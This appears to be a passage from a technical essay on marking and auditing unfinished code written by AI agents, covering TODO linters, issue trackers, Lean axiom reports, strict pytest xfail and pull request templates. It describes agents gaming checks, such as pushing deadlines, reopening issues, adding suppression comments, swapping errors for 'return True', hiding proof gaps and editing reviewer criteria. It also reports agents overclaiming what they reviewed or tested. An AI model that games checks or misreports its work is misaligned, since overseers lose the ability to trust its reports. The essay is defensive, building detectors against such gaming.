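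Some linters read a deadline from the TODO comment. sindresorhus's *Rule proposal*, for a set of JavaScript rules called eslint-plugin-unicorn, suggested that `TODO [2018-05-01]` should trigger a report from that date onwards, and `TODO [>=2]` from version 2 of the software. A separate package, *eslint-plugin-no-expired-todo-comments*, raises an error once the date in a comment has passed. The main objection, already raised in the proposal, is that an unrelated contributor may get the report only because they were working on the day it came due. A later complaint, eslint-plugin-unicorn's *`expiring-todo-comments` should not throw in the recommended setting* (2021), asked for a warning instead of an error, since teams generally don't want their checks to start failing on a set date.

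An expiry date catches forgotten work without a tracker, but it doesn't show that anyone accepted the delay, and the agent can choose the date. These rules accept a deadline in 2099, and an agent sent to fix a failing build could clear the error by typing a later year. A version number is a little harder to push back unnoticed, because the team already has to decide what goes into version 2. Tests can also enforce an expiry.

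### Tools that look up the issue

*todocheck* (presmihaylov, 2020) reports an error if a TODO comment is malformed, or if the issue it refers to doesn't exist or is closed. It works with seven trackers, including GitHub, GitLab and Jira. It needs no configuration for a public GitHub project because it can work out the tracker's address from the repository.

For a private project, the tool needs an access token, which it stores in a file that only the current user can open. An agent running under that user's account could open the file too. If the token also allows changes to issues, the agent could reopen a closed issue and then pass the check. A team can avoid this by running the tool on its build server with a read-only token.

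*todocheck* requires the issue number immediately after `TODO`, as in `TODO 431:`. It would therefore report the comment in `fx_rate()` as malformed, although a human would easily understand it.

*krank* (Bouchard, 2025) looks for issue links in comments, whether or not they contain the word TODO. It lists the linked issues that are open and fails if any have closed. Bouchard's example is a workaround for a bug in someone else's software, which tends to stay in the code for years after the bug is fixed. Stubs can also outlast the problem that made them necessary. If `refund()` is waiting for a fix in the bank's software library, the agent can cite the library's own issue, and *krank* will fail once that issue closes. This reference is harder to fake than most, because the agent normally has no control over another project's tracker. But the agent can exempt a line from the check by adding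 a comment containing `krank:ignore-line`.

Two tools tie the code more closely to Jira. *jira-todo* retrieves the issue and checks whether its type and status are acceptable. If a team created a status such as "delay agreed" and let only people set it, this check could come close to showing that someone accepted the stub, though that person may have had a different function in mind. *todo checker* is built for a workflow in which nobody can add a TODO without a ticket or close a ticket that still has TODOs. It also comments on each ticket with a list of the TODOs that depend on it. Whoever opens issue 431 to plan next month's work can see that `fx_rate()` depends on it, and can spot a function that doesn't belong there.

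None of these tools checks whether the issue describes the missing code. A simple approximation is to search the issue for the function's name, but a sensible issue titled "Sell in Japan and Korea" might never mention `fx_rate()`. A language model can compare the comment, the function and the issue, and send doubtful matches to a person. The model should see the function's code because an agent that wrote both the comment and the issue can easily make them agree.

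### When the comment and the issue drift apart

If someone closes issue 431 while `fx_rate()` still returns 1.0, *todocheck* fails the build, while an add-on to ianlewis's *todos*, a tool that lists TODO comments, reopens the issue. Reopening is right if the person who closed the issue believed the work was complete. If the owner closed it because the shop will never sell abroad, reopening it would overturn that decision, and the comment should change instead. Only the discussion in the issue can show which case applies, so a person should read it before any agent resolves the mismatch by deleting the TODO.

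A missing comment is harder to notice than a closed issue. All the lookup tools start from comments that are in the code, so if an agent tidies up `fx_rate()` and removes the TODO, they have nothing to check. The function goes back to being a silent stub. A comparison of the code before and after the pull request can catch this:

```text
for each tracked TODO that the pull request deletes:
    f = the function that contained it
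    if f still exists and only its comments have changed:
        flag "declaration removed, stub still there"
    else if the issue is open and no other TODO cites it:
        ask a reviewer whether the work is finished
```

The second condition is there because a trivial edit, such as renaming a variable, would defeat the first.

References can also break when nobody has touched the work. Chromium moved to a new issue tracker with new numbers, which left old numbers in comments throughout its code. Chromium's *Migrate TODOs referencing old crbug IDs to the new issue tracker IDs* describes a bulk rewrite that had to recognise nine forms of the old reference, from full web addresses to bare numbers, and use a table to replace each old number with the new one. A bare number is the form most likely to break, since after a move it may point to nothing or to an unrelated issue. A full address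 still records which tracker the author meant.

In *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) give some evidence on how long neglected code lasts. They ran linters and a security scanner on 302,600 commits (saved sets of changes) that carried the mark of an AI coding tool, in 6,299 GitHub repositories, then looked for the same problems in the latest version of each project. Of the 464,900 problems they tracked, 22.7% were still there. The share did not rise or fall steadily with age. It was 21.3% for problems less than three months old, 28.2% at three to six months, 19.4% at six to nine months and 22.8% for those older than nine months.

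These were mostly problems such as unused variables and overly broad error handlers, not TODO comments, so the survival rate for stubs may be quite different. Liu and colleagues also counted a problem as gone when they could no longer find a match, whatever the reason. Any study of TODOs would face a worse version of this difficulty, because deleting a comment is usually much quicker than finishing the function.

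### What people write about AI-generated code

Programmers sometimes leave TODO comments on code that an AI tool wrote. In *"TODO: Fix the Mess Gemini Created"*, Al Mujahid and Imran (2026) collected 6,540 distinct comments that mention such tools, from public Python and JavaScript projects between November 2022 and July 2025. They kept the 96 that contained the words TODO, FIXME, HACK or XXX. After reading these, they discarded 15 that described no real use of AI or no real shortcoming.

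The remaining 81 comments all admit what researchers call technical debt, meaning work that somebody will have to do later because of a shortcut now. The two researchers sorted them by type, with close agreement between their separate labels:

| Type of debt | Comments | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Design, such as a poor structure or a temporary workaround | 33 | 40.7% |
| Requirement, meaning incomplete code | 17 | 21.0% |
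| Test, meaning missing or inadequate tests | 17 | 21.0% |
| Defect | 11 | 13.6% |
| Documentation | 3 | 3.7% |

The 17 requirement comments are the closest to stub declarations. One, "TODO created by Gemini", is attached to a function that only prints "TODO implement me", although someone had since commented out the whole function.

Al Mujahid and Imran compared their figures with an older study of comments unrelated to AI. In that study, design made up 71.8% of the debt, incomplete code 14.2% and testing 2.1%. They suggest that people who use AI put off finishing and checking the code more often, though they call this exploratory. The sample is small, and how they found the comments may explain some of the difference. When programmers note that ChatGPT wrote a function, it is often because they haven't checked it. In 34 of the 81 comments, the writer was unsure about the AI's work, and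 one admitted to having "no clue" what part of a function did.

The study treats the comments as developers' remarks about AI-assisted code, so they are not agents' declarations about their own stubs. An agent that leaves `TODO: issue 431` has no reason to add that an AI wrote it, so the search would have missed that comment. The 81 comments therefore don't measure how often agents declare their stubs or how accurate those declarations are.

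None of the quoted admissions cites an issue, though one has a date and another a username. A later reader who finds "TODO: Does not work. It's just generated from ChatGPT" knows to be careful but has no linked issue to check to see whether anybody is dealing with it.

### Issues that the agent files, borrows or overloads

An issue number used to be modest evidence that a person thought the work worth recording. Silverstein (2018) writes that to create a ticket, a programmer has to break off from the code, fill in all the fields and explain the context. Silverstein considers this unnecessary for minor problems, where a TODO is useful because it takes so little effort. An agent with access to the tracker can file a ticket in seconds, so an issue number is no longer evidence that a person thought about the work.

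Suppose the agent can't finish `refund()`, opens issue 412 with the title "Implement refunds", and cites it in the error message. The reference has the right form, and the issue exists, is open and describes exactly this gap. It fails only the acceptance check, because nobody but the agent has seen it. Filing the issue was still useful because it made the unfinished work visible to people who plan from the tracker and never read the code. A detector should treat the stub as declared and waiting for a decision.

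The tracker usually has enough information to identify this case. If the agent's account created the issue after the task began, and no person has since replied or changed its status, there is no sign that anyone accepted it. This test works only if the agent has its own account. An agent that uses an engineer's token will file issues in the engineer's name, and a later reviewer may mistake them for the engineer's decisions.

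Banning agents from filing issues would remove the benefit along with the problem, but requiring an issue for every TODO could produce too many issues. In the 2025 Chromium discussion, another participant imagined a tool that would replace every badly formed TODO with a new bug, and worried about the spam. An agent required to file an issue for every TODO might add dozens in an afternoon, and if people stop reading them, they can't approve them. A separate queue for issues filed by agents, with a limit on how many can wait there, would keep the load manageable. Once the queue is full, the agent would have to finish something or ask.

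An agent may also cite an existing issue that is unrelated to the stub. If `refund()` cites issue 398, "Checkout page is slow", the reference passes the form, existence and status checks. A person opened 398 and perhaps scheduled it for the next release, so the stub also appears to have human backing. The agent may simply have mistyped the number or picked the first search result about payments. A reviewer who follows the link will notice the mismatch, and an automated comparison of the issue with the function should catch the most obvious cases.

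Issues with vague titles are harder to judge. Suppose an agent leaves fourteen stubs in the payments code, all citing issue 405, "Finish payments". Each reference is accurate in a sense, but the issue stays open until the last stub is gone, so its status can't be used to tell whether any of the other thirteen remain. If an engineer commented "fine, after launch" on the issue while thinking only of printed receipts, a check for acceptance could also count that comment as approval of the stubs for refunds and exchange rates.

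Several TODOs can reasonably share an issue if one decision covers them all. Silverstein points out that one bug may affect many places, and that it is often easier to mark each one with a TODO than to describe them all in the ticket. For example, fourteen functions that need the same new currency table can share an issue. Refunds, receipts and fraud checks need separate issues, because the team might accept a launch without printed receipts but refuse one without fraud checks.

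A program can count the stubs that cite each issue, since *todos* can export every comment with its reference. A high count alone shouldn't block a merge, but it is a good reason to ask for the issue to list each stubbed function and when it is due. An engineer can then accept the stubs for receipts and refuse those for fraud checks, and the approval won't cover any stubs the agent adds later.

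## Marks that spread or expire automatically

The TODO above `fx_rate()` helps only people who open that file. If somebody later writes the real function, nothing in Python makes them delete the comment, so it may mislead readers for years.

Some languages and test tools automatically spread marks, expire them, or do both. A mark spreads if the tool also marks everything that depends on the unfinished part. It expires if leaving it in place after the part is finished causes a failure or a warning. Either way, nobody has to remember the declaration after the agent has made it.

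### How `sorry` spreads in Lean

The clearest example of a mark that spreads comes from proof assistants, programs that check mathematical proofs. In Lean, one of the most widely used, an author can write `sorry` in place of a proof.

Suppose the shop charges a fee of a tenth of the price, rounded down to a whole cent. The first theorem below is a lemma, a smaller result used in later proofs. It states that the fee is never more than the price. The second uses the lemma to show that the fee is never more than the price plus one cent.

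```lean
theorem fee_le_price (p : Nat) : p / 10 ≤ p := by
  sorry

theorem fee_le_total (p : Nat) : p / 10 ≤ p + 1 :=
  Nat.le_trans (fee_le_price p) (Nat.le_succ p)

#print axioms fee_le_total
```

Lean accepts the file. It gives the warning "declaration uses 'sorry'" for the lemma but no warning for the second theorem, whose own proof is complete. In the editor, the second theorem even gets the blue double tick of a proved result. Lean's reference manual explains that the ticks ignore gaps in the results that a theorem depends on. The last line of the file asks for a report that includes them:

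```text
'fee_le_total' depends on axioms: [sorryAx]
```

An axiom is a statement that Lean accepts without proof. `sorry` uses an axiom called `sorryAx`, which can be used to prove any statement, even a false one. According to Lean's *Axioms*, the `#print axioms` command lists every axiom that a result relies on, directly or through other results. Finished mathematics routinely uses three standard axioms, so an auditor looks for any others.

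Replacing `sorry` with the lemma's one-line proof (`exact Nat.div_le_self p 10`) removes `sorryAx` from the reports for both theorems, without any edit to the second theorem.

In the Zulip Chat Archive (2024), a record of discussions among Lean users, one user asked how Lean ensures that no part of a long proof relies on an unproven lemma. Kevin Buzzard replied that proofs using such a lemma still compile, but the `sorry` marking the missing proof spreads to them. This suits an intentional stub, because other people can build on the unfinished part while the gap stays on record.

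A team can also save the report it expects. `#guard_msgs` compares a command's output with the text above it and gives an error if they differ:

```lean
/-- info: 'fee_le_total' depends on axioms: [sorryAx] -/
#guard_msgs in
#print axioms fee_le_total
```

Lean's developers suggest comparing the axiom report with a saved copy to catch new axioms that arrive with a library update. The comparison also makes a stub declaration expire, because proving the stubbed lemma changes the report, which then no longer matches the saved copy.

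Lean's axiom report lists `sorryAx` only once, so a second unfinished lemma would not change it. A named axiom can identify the specific gap. In the Zulip Chat Archive (2022), Reid Barton suggested turning the unproven lemma into an axiom. Kyle Miller pointed out that a new axiom gives no warning, and wrote a workaround for the version of Lean then in use that gave a warning and let the user choose the name. If the name were `awaiting_issue_412`, the report for every theorem that depends on the gap would include the issue number.

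Rocq, a proof assistant formerly called Coq, names each gap by default. Its `Admitted` command abandons a proof and declares the goal an axiom, as Coq's *proof mode* explains. `Print Assumptions` then lists that axiom for any theorem that relies on it. If a theorem has no assumptions, the command displays "Closed under the global context", according to Rocq's *vernacular commands*. An auditor can therefore see which lemmas are unproved, because each has its own entry. However, an abandoned proof looks the same in the list as an axiom the author adopted on purpose, whereas `sorryAx` always means that something is incomplete.

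### Auditing proofs written by AI

AI systems now write proofs too long for anyone to search by eye. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the company's model Claude. The proof is roughly 17 million lines of Lean, according to the Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*. The non-profit that develops Lean ran the code through Lean's checker and expressed full confidence in the proof the next day.

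Checking which axioms a proof depends on is more reliable than searching it for `sorry`. Bodla and Yang (2026), in *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving*, audited every compiled proof from their experiments. On PutnamBench, a set of competition problems, the model DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B produced proofs that compiled and passed the standard scan for `sorry` but depended on the axiom `sorryAx`. With 32 attempts per problem, the audit removed 4 such proofs when the model worked alone and 11 when a search program guided it. With 128 attempts, it removed 8 and 19, respectively. Bodla and Yang don't attribute the counts to the search method. Earlier research had found that the model exploited a fault in Lean 4.9.0 that let the `apply?` command leave a gap without reporting a `sorry`.

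The axiom report has had faults. In the Zulip Chat Archive (2025), Thomas Zhu warned that Lean's routine for collecting axioms returned an empty list for an example where it should have listed a `sorry`. Auditors therefore combine several checks. The proof checker in *AXLE* (2026) rejects a proof that contains `sorry`, uses an axiom outside the standard three or proves a statement other than the one given. To save time, it assumes that each result went through Lean's kernel, the small program that checks proofs. Code that inserts an unchecked result could therefore get past the checker, though according to *AXLE* this is rarely a problem with AI-generated proofs.

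Lean's developers class AI-generated proofs that nobody has reviewed as potentially malicious, and recommend checking them with a tool called comparator. Somebody trustworthy writes a challenge file with the theorem statements and a `sorry` in place of each proof. The AI submits a separate file with the proofs. Comparator builds the AI's file in a sandbox, confirms that its theorem statements exactly match those in the challenge file, checks the proofs and rejects any axiom that isn't on the permitted list.

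A simple count of placeholders would report the challenge file as unfinished. *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (2026) examines ten results that an OpenAI model had proved and formalised. The repository's metadata listed no `sorry` placeholders in the main results, and the audit warns against counting deliberate placeholders in challenge files against those results. An axiom report avoids this false positive without a list of exemptions, because the finished theorem doesn't depend on the challenge file.

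### What an axiom report misses

If `fee_le_total` had used a hundredth of the price by mistake, its axiom report could still be clean, because Lean would have checked the proof of a statement about the wrong fee.

Agents can also hide a gap in the theorem statement. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\*=RE* (Lu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes a project in which agents wrote 126,367 lines of Lean for a result in quantum complexity theory. On 29 April 2026 the project had only one explicit `sorry` left, but 114 of its 283 target statements were still not fully formalised. Some proofs compiled because an agent had added the missing step as an assumption, which left that step to be proved in later theorems. When audits restored the intended statements, the number of `sorry` placeholders rose from one to a peak of ten, then fell to zero on 23 May. The rise was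 an improvement because a tool could now count the gaps that had been hidden.

The agents also wrote something similar to `fx_rate()`. Part of the proof needed the difference between each operator in a family and the family's average. An early version defined every difference as zero, so the next claim, that the differences add up to zero, was trivially true and needed no `sorry`. But a later chapter needed the real differences, and its proof could not be completed until an agent wrote the proper definition.

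To catch some of these cases, Lu and colleagues built a scanner that flags names associated with unproved assumptions. When they ran its final version on old copies of the project, it flagged 63 declarations in the copy from 6 May and none in copies from 11 May, the day the scanner joined the automatic checks, or later. They also loaded the AI reviewers' instructions from a protected branch so that an agent could not loosen the criteria for its own work. A saved axiom report needs the same protection, because an agent that can edit it can add `sorryAx` to the expected list.

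People make mistakes in formal statements too. For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026), researchers formalised and reviewed 50 statements by hand, and AI audits then revealed mistakes in 11 of them. In *EconCSLib* (2026), a library of formalised economics and computation research, the most common problems arose in comparing the Lean statements with the papers. One example was a claim that the Lean version assumed instead of proving.

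A correct formal proof can also differ from the text published with it. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that OpenAI's Lean proof for the Navier-Stokes problem does not correspond to the accompanying paper, according to the Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution. Even so, the Lean check is not evidence for the paper's argument.

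Somebody therefore has to read the statements, but not necessarily the whole project. *Lean Atlas* (2026) presents a tool that follows a main theorem's dependencies and drops those that matter only inside proofs, because Lean has already checked the proofs. The reviewer reads only the remaining dependencies, which could change the theorem's meaning. This cut the amount to review by 99% in one project that was mostly proofs, but by only 27.3% in one that was mostly definitions.

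### A test that has to fail

Ordinary code can't borrow Lean's axioms, but a test can give `refund()` a mark that expires. The Python tool pytest lets a programmer label a test as an expected failure, or xfail:

```python
@pytest.mark.xfail(
    raises=NotImplementedError,
    strict=True,
    reason="refunds: see issue 412",
)
def test_refund_amount():
    receipt = refund("payment-17", 20)
    assert receipt.amount == 20
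```

The test describes what the finished function should do. Its result depends on the state of `refund()`:

| State of `refund()` | What happens in the test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Still the stub | `NotImplementedError` | Expected failure; the test suite passes |
| Written correctly | The test passes | Unexpected pass; the suite fails until someone removes the label |
| Written, but refunds the wrong amount | `AssertionError` | Ordinary failure |
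| Error replaced by `return True` | `AttributeError`, because `True` has no amount | Ordinary failure |

The last two results come from the `raises` argument. pytest's *How to use skip and xfail* explains that a test counts as a regular failure if it fails with an error not listed in `raises`. The second result comes from `strict=True`. Without it, pytest reports the unexpected pass in its summary but the suite still succeeds, so the old label can stay for years. Strict mode is off by default, though a team can turn it on for a whole project.

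When the engineer who writes `refund()` removes the label, the test becomes a normal check that refunds keep working, so it doesn't need replacing, unlike the earlier test of `cancel_order()`.

An expected failure can happen for the wrong reason. *How and why I use pytest's xfail* (2021) describes a test that was meant to expose a bug with negative numbers but failed because of a mistyped variable name, so it would have kept failing after somebody fixed the bug. Naming the expected error would have exposed the typo, though the post calls this "a very blunt instrument". `NotImplementedError` is more specific than most errors, but it doesn't identify the function that raised it. If a finished `refund()` calls a receipt function that is still a stub, the test will still fail as expected, and its label will still cite issue 412 even though the missing code is now in the receipt function.

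The mark's reliability also depends on the test's assertion. If the test called `refund()` but checked nothing, an agent could write `return True`, get the unexpected pass, remove the label as pytest requires, and leave a silent stub with a passing test. Someone other than the agent should write or review the assertion. That person doesn't need to know how refunds work internally. The 2021 post recommends expected-failure tests partly because users can state what the software should do without being able to build it.

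The method even works for `fx_rate()`, which raises no error. A test could assert that the rate from euros to yen isn't 1.0 and expect an `AssertionError` for now.

Several similar-looking labels never expire. Pytest doesn't run a skipped test, or an xfail test with `run=False`, so neither can pass unexpectedly. Calling `pytest.xfail()` inside a test ends the test at that line, so it can't pass unexpectedly either. A detector that exempts stubs with expected-failure tests should therefore read the arguments and accept only tests that are marked strict and that run.

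### Suppressions that expire

A suppression is a comment or attribute that tells a tool to ignore a problem in one place. Older kinds give no warning once the problem is gone. For example, `@ts-ignore` in TypeScript, a version of JavaScript with type checking, hides every error on the next line. Klocwork's *JS.TS.PREFER.TS.EXPECT.ERROR* warns that people forget these comments, which then hide any new error on that line.

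Microsoft's *Announcing TypeScript 3.9* (2020) introduced `@ts-expect-error` as an alternative to `@ts-ignore`. Both hide an error on the next line, but if that line has no error, `@ts-expect-error` makes TypeScript report "Unused '@ts-expect-error' directive." Josh Goldberg, who implemented it, compares it to an option in the linter ESLint that reports unused suppressions. Microsoft still suggests `@ts-ignore` in some situations, such as during an upgrade, when a line may cause an error in one version of TypeScript but not the other.

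The TypeScript comment has a narrow use for stubs. If the shop's cancellation page calls a `refund()` that doesn't exist yet, the comment can hide the resulting error. It expires once somebody adds a function with the right types, even if that function only throws an exception or returns a made-up value, because such a stub causes no type error.

Rust's version can track the stub itself. The Rust team's *Rust 1.81.0* (2024) introduced the `expect` attribute, which silences a named warning and produces a new one if the expected warning doesn't occur. An agent can choose what should end the exemption:

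```rust
#[expect(clippy::todo, reason = "refunds: see issue 412")]
fn refund() { todo!() }

#[expect(dead_code, reason = "no receipts before launch")]
fn print_receipt() { todo!() }
```

The first attribute expires when somebody replaces `todo!()` with working code, since Clippy then has nothing to warn about. The second expires when the program starts to use the function. The compiler normally warns about a function that nothing calls, so adding a call leaves the expectation unfulfilled, as Ojeda describes in documentation for the Linux kernel. A warning at that point is useful for a stub, because the program has just started to depend on the missing work.

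Clippy has one rule that suggests replacing the older `allow` attribute with `expect`, and another that requires a reason with `allow`. A team that banned `todo!()` and enabled the first rule could exempt individual stubs without leaving permanent suppressions behind. Like the other linter rules, neither checks who agreed to the exemption.

All of these marks expire only when the code changes. If nobody works on `refund()`, its test will keep failing as expected long after the release in which the team had planned to add refunds. A deadline in a TODO catches this problem, because it expires if the work hasn't been done by that date. A stub with an approved end date needs both a deadline and a mark that expires when the code changes.

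### Tracing `refund()` through a call graph

Python has no equivalent of `#print axioms` for functions. Lean can produce its report because a finished proof refers to every result it uses, and because the theorem's statement fixes what the proof has to establish. If a step is missing, Lean rejects the proof unless something like `sorryAx` stands in for it. A function named `fx_rate()` should return a real exchange rate, but Python accepts `return 1.0` as a complete function, so it requires no placeholder that could be traced through the code that calls it.

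`refund()` at least contains an error that a detector can recognise. To see what else depends on it, a tool can build a call graph, which is a map of the functions that call each other. Part of the shop's graph might look like this:

```text
/cancel-order    ->  cancel_order()    ->  refund()
/request-refund  ->  request_refund()  ->  refund()
/pay             ->  checkout()        ->  fx_rate(), charge()
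```

The tool starts from the known stubs and works backwards:

```text
affected = all functions labelled as stubs
repeat until nothing changes:
    for each call from function A to function B:
        if B is in affected, add A to affected
list each web address that leads to an affected function,
    with the chain of calls that connects it to the stub
```

When the tool starts from `refund()`, it lists `/cancel-order` and `/request-refund` but not `/pay`. If `fx_rate()` still has its TODO, the tool can also start there and add `/pay`. Without the TODO, the tool won't treat `fx_rate()` as a stub, so the payment page looks finished.

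The graph can also miss calls that Python chooses only while the program runs:

```python
actions = {"cancel": cancel_order, "refund": refund}
actions[request.action](request.data)
```

No line here calls `refund()` by name. A tool can count any mention of a function as a possible call, which would catch this example but also raise some false alarms. That doesn't help if the program builds the function's name from text, as in `getattr(payments, request.action)`. The tool should list such lines as unresolved, so that a reviewer doesn't mistake an incomplete graph for a clean one. A JavaScript button also breaks the graph, because it reaches the Python code through a web address. The tool needs the shop's table of addresses to connect the two.

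In other cases the graph overstates the problem. A theorem that relies on `sorryAx` is unproven, but a function that can reach a stub may still work for nearly everyone. If `cancel_order()` called `refund()` only for paid orders, it could still cancel unpaid orders safely. A reviewer can use the chain of calls to see where to look, but has to judge how much the gap matters.

A stub's wrong data can spread through storage as well as through function calls. If `checkout()` uses the false exchange rate and saves the total in a database, the monthly accounts will contain the error even though the accounting program never calls `fx_rate()`.

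If the tool rebuilds the graph for every pull request, its marks also expire. Once `refund()` no longer raises the error, both pages drop off the list. They would also drop off if an agent replaced the error with `return True`, so the team still needs the expected-failure test, which would fail in that case.

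## Lists of unfinished work in pull requests

A call graph covers only code that exists. If the task also asked for discount codes and the agent never started on them, no function raises an error, and there is nowhere to put a TODO or an expected-failure test. The agent can still write "Discount codes: not started" in the pull request description.

The description can also list code that is complete but untested. If the bank's test server accepts every card, nobody has seen what the shop does when a customer's card is declined. A placeholder detector is unlikely to flag `charge()`, because nothing is missing from it. Yang and colleagues found a similar omission in an agent's report on a rebuilt plugin. The plugin had passed a start-up test with a fake client in 19 milliseconds, and the agent assured the user that it would start without hanging. It hung on the user's next attempt, because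 the test had never used the real services. If the agent had written "not tested with the real services", the report would have been accurate and the user would have known what to try first.

A list also makes it easier to explain why work is unfinished. If refunds and fraud checks both need the same missing bank password, the agent can explain that once and ask for the password, instead of repeating the explanation in several files.

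But a developer who opens the payments file next year won't see the description. On GitHub it stays on the pull request's page unless the team copies it into the commit message. The list therefore works best alongside the error in `refund()`.

### Prose, task lists and drafts

Free prose is the easiest format to request. *SWE-Clar* (2026), a benchmark in which agents build software from incomplete client requirements, tells the coding agent to check its work before delivery and "honestly identify anything unfinished". The prompt sets no format for the answer. Prose suits awkward cases, such as a function that works for cards but not for gift vouchers, but it also makes it easy to avoid a firm commitment. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (2026), a study of how developers answer AI review comments, quotes a developer who promised that a problem "will be addressed in a follow-up PR". The reply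 describes the work but gives no issue number or date. If the follow-up never comes, nobody will find the promise in the issue tracker.

A task list is a set of checkboxes. On GitHub, a line starting with `- [ ]` appears as an empty box and one starting with `- [x]` as a ticked box. *Large-Scale Study of GitHub Copilot Trajectories* (Sohail, Kurmantayev and colleagues, 2026) examines 7,581 pull requests by GitHub's Copilot agent. When a developer assigns it an issue, Copilot opens a pull request, puts a plan with a checklist in the description, and updates the description as it works. Because the agent writes the plan from the task, the list can include a feature such as discount codes before any of it is implemented.

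An empty box doesn't show whether the team deferred the item, the agent failed at it, or the agent finished it without ticking the box. A ticked box is only the agent's claim that the item is done. The agent can also delete an item it didn't finish, but GitHub keeps the description's edit history, so a reviewer can compare the first plan with the final list and ask about any missing items.

An agent can get even a simple count of unfinished work wrong. In one case that Yang and colleagues describe, a project had 6 files of pending tasks and the agent added 4 more, but it reported that the number had gone from 6 to 14. When the user asked how that had happened, the agent recounted and corrected the total in the project's status file to 10.

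Draft status applies to the whole pull request. GitHub won't merge a draft until someone marks it as ready for review, so the status is useful while the agent is still working. It can't declare an intentional stub, because the team wants to merge the stub. Someone has to remove the draft status to merge the payments change, and after that nobody can use it to learn that `refund()` is a stub.

Some maintainers don't want unfinished AI work even as a draft pull request. In *Your vibe coded slop PR is not welcome*, Saffron, who works on the forum software Discourse, divides AI-assisted changes to open-source projects into prototypes and pull requests that are ready for review. Saffron asks people to share prototypes as branches and explain that they were exploring an idea, because every incomplete pull request takes attention away from contributions that are ready to merge. A change with one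 approved stub could still count as ready if its author has read all the code, vouches for it and says what is missing.

### A fixed section, with an entry for `refund()`

A template can give unfinished work its own heading and ask for the same details each time, as GSD, a workflow for coding agents, does with its "Known Stubs" heading. If the lead engineer has agreed to move refunds to the next release, the entry could look like this:

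```markdown
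## Unfinished work

**`refund()` raises an error for every payment**
- Where: `shop/payments.py`, lines 4-5, commit `9f3c2e1`
- Affects: `/cancel-order` and `/request-refund`
- Reason: the plan puts refunds in the next release
- Issue: #412
- Until: release 2.4
- Approved by: the lead engineer, in a comment on #412
- Test: `test_refund_amount` (strict expected failure)
```

The line number is the part of the entry most likely to become wrong. Adding an import at the top of the file moves `refund()` down, so the entry also needs the function's name and the commit that the line number refers to. If nobody has approved the stub, the "Approved by" line should read "nobody yet". For the discount codes, "Where" would be "no code yet", followed by the part of the task that asked for them.

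An agent asked only for "stubs" might list `refund()` and omit `fx_rate()`, which looks finished. The template should ask separately about functions that return fixed values, requested features with no code, and paths that nobody has run. It should also require the agent to write "None known" when it has nothing to list, because an empty section could mean that the agent found no gaps or that it never looked.

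A direct request doesn't guarantee an honest answer. For *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, researchers asked agents to review sets of files and report how they had scoped the review. In 774 runs, the agent never saw some of the files. It admitted this in 152 of them, didn't mention it in 213, and claimed to have read everything in 409. These were file reviews, not pull requests, and the prompts did not ask for a list of unread files. A fixed section for unfinished work might get more honest answers, since someone would notice if it were blank, but an agent could still falsely write "None known".

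### What agents and projects ask for now

Project rules usually focus on what the author did. In its tips for contributors, Chromium asks for a description of what the change does and why that will still make sense years later. Google comes closer to asking for a list of gaps. Under its general guide, in the copy kept by Advinans, authors should mention any shortcomings of their approach. A conscientious author would include `refund()` under that rule, but wouldn't have to give a location or an issue number for each gap.

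Templates for agents have a similar emphasis. *Create Pull Request*, one developer's instructions for Claude Code, includes a summary of the changes and a test plan with checkboxes, but no heading for unfinished work. *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) recommends that agents give reviewers the reasons for their design, evidence that they ran the tests, and a confidence score for the safety of the patch. An agent could supply all of these for the payments change without mentioning `refund()`.

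The Claude Code instructions also say that if the task has an issue, the pull request's description must start with "Closes" and the issue number. This makes GitHub close the issue when the pull request reaches the main branch. If the agent's task was issue 412 and it left `refund()` as a stub, the merge would close the only record that refunds are still missing. *Do Autonomous Agents Contribute Test Code?* (Haque, Ingale and Csallner, 2026) examined agents' pull requests that were each paired with a single issue. After a merge, between 93% and 100% of those issues were closed, depending on the agent and on whether the change touched tests. An agent that finishes only part of an issue should therefore write "Part of #412", which doesn't make GitHub close the issue.

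A list also needs updating as the code changes, which Copilot partly automates. GitHub's *Copilot coding agent keeps pull request titles and bodies up to date* (2025) announced that the agent would revise a pull request's title and body as it responded to feedback.

Many human authors provide much less. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) cites earlier studies in which 34% of pull request descriptions were empty and 34.3% of pull requests had no link to an issue. Agents can fill in a long template with almost no effort, so a team can reasonably ask more of them, as long as somebody checks the answers.

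### When the description and the change disagree

*Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Gong, Pinna and colleagues, January 2026) measured how well agents' descriptions match their changes. The study used 23,247 closed pull requests from AIDev, a public collection of agents' work on GitHub. OpenAI Codex, Copilot, Devin, Cursor and Claude Code wrote the pull requests, all for projects with more than 100 stars, GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks.

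Reading that many by hand was impractical, so Gong and colleagues gave each one a similarity score between 0 and 1:

```text
score = 0.3 × scope + 0.4 × file types + 0.3 × task type
```

The scope part compares the length of the description with the amount of changed code. The file-type part checks whether the agent changed the kinds of file that the description mentions, such as tests or documentation. The last part compares the description's wording with the type of task, such as a bug fix or a new feature. A score below 0.61 counted as high inconsistency.

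With these weights, a complete mismatch in file types is enough by itself to flag a pull request, because perfect marks on the other two parts add up to only 0.6. A complete mismatch in scope or task type alone leaves 0.7, which passes. The file-type part could therefore penalise an honest list of unfinished work. If an agent writes "No tests cover refunds yet" and changes no test files, the description mentions tests that aren't in the change. Unless the scoring method accounts for the "no", the admission will count as a false claim.

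The score can't detect that `fx_rate()` is a stub. A description of currency conversion looks consistent with a change that adds a currency function, even though the function always returns 1.0.

The score flagged 406 pull requests, or 1.7%. To test it, two researchers read 600 pull requests and labelled each as aligned, partially aligned or misaligned. Of the 31 that the score flagged, 23 were misaligned (a precision of 0.742), and it missed 19 of the 42 misaligned ones (a recall of 0.548). Both rates rest on small numbers. Gong and colleagues also used these labels to choose the 0.61 cut-off, though it barely changed when they repeated the choice on different parts of the data. The score is a rough test, so the true share of misleading descriptions could be considerably higher than 1.7%.

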